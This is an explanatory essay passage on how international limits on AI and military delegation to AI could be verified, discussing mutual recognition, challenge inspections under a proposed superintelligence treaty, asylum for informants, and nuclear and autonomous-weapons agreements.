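Under mutual recognition, regulators accept one another's findings. A Californian regulator might rely on its Irish counterpart's report from inspecting a claims office in Dublin. This avoids most disputes over sovereignty and private data, and inspectors who know the local language and law may do a better job.

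When regulators rely on each other's checks, they can all repeat one regulator's mistake. Before the 737 MAX crashes, aviation authorities around the world had relied heavily on the aircraft's American certification. After the second crash, China grounded it before the United States did, and European officials insisted on reviewing the design themselves before it could fly in Europe again. A regulator may also want to protect a national champion, as Germany's financial regulator seemed to do with Wirecard. The Californian regulator could reduce both risks by choosing some of the claims itself and sending staff to Dublin to re-examine them.

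### Inspecting on demand

A challenge inspection lets one party to an agreement demand a visit to a place where it suspects a violation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, include such inspections in a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that believes superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs and keeps AI chips in monitored facilities. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

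The draft would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and much of that research could be done without many chips. Checking limits on delegation poses a similar problem. To check the research ban, Scher and colleagues rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. The United States and China would also check compliance independently, so neither would have to trust the other's inspectors.

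The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows challenge inspections, yet no member asked for one in the convention's first 25 years. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing looks foolish and may face a demand in return. Inspected states worry about spying, and Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information.

The convention's timetable would also be too slow for checking a delegation limit. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, which adds up to five days. Emptying a large data centre in that time would be difficult and conspicuous, but an army could put officers back at their consoles within minutes. Inspectors would need sealed records from before the challenge, because what they saw on arrival would prove very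 little.

Scher and colleagues would pressure violators with sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. That might work against a small country, but it is much less clear what would happen if the violator were the United States or China, since each is essential to the coalition and can retaliate. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet.

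### Offering asylum to informants

If an insider's own government is breaking the limit, the insider may be able to speak safely only from abroad. An agreement could require its members to give asylum to people who report violations and to their families, since a government can punish relatives who stay behind. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how valuable a single defector can be.

Believing an insider report can also be a mistake. An Iraqi engineer known by the code name Curveball sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told its intelligence service that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used the story in its case for the 2003 invasion. In 2011 he admitted that he had made it up. People seeking asylum have a strong motive to tell officials what those officials want to hear, so the verifier should treat their reports as a reason to look for other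 evidence.

The accused government would probably call the informant a traitor or a spy, and an offer of asylum could make it less willing to let its officers meet foreign inspectors. This objection is serious for a new agreement between rivals, but it matters less where the officers would never have been allowed to speak.

### Nuclear weapons and the Geneva talks

None of these remedies gives a state much leverage over a rival's armed forces. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a limit on delegation, but it has no verification provisions, and the two governments didn't define human control.

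A verifier would have almost no cases to sample, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Inspectors could ask to watch exercises or read launch procedures, but these are among a state's best-guarded secrets. The wording also allows AI to shape the decision. If software shows incoming missiles and recommends a response within six minutes, the president may have little more than formal authority over the decision.

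The statement may be worth something even without checks. In Avenhaus's model, a state complies when it gains little from cheating. Most leaders don't want to let a computer start a nuclear war, so the temptation to cheat comes from the fear that an enemy could kill the leadership before it can respond. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation. By most accounts, it still kept people in the final step, passing the power to launch to a few officers in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the leadership had gone silent.

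An army gains much more from letting software choose targets in an ordinary battle, where speed can decide who survives. After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. *The Science Diplomat* reported that experts have two years to produce a text. The United States had proposed a slower path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal for inspections.

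Harack and colleagues rated weapons agreements as the hardest kind of AI agreement to verify, and armies can't be threatened with delisting from a stock exchange as companies can. States would have to rely mainly on reciprocity, each opening some of its records in order to see the others'. Some agreements have gained stronger checks later. The IAEA's members approved broader inspection powers in 1997, six years after inspectors in Iraq uncovered a nuclear weapons programme that routine visits had missed. If the Geneva text at least required armed forces to seal a record of each remote attack, as Gubrud and Altmann propose, later inspectors would have those records to examine.
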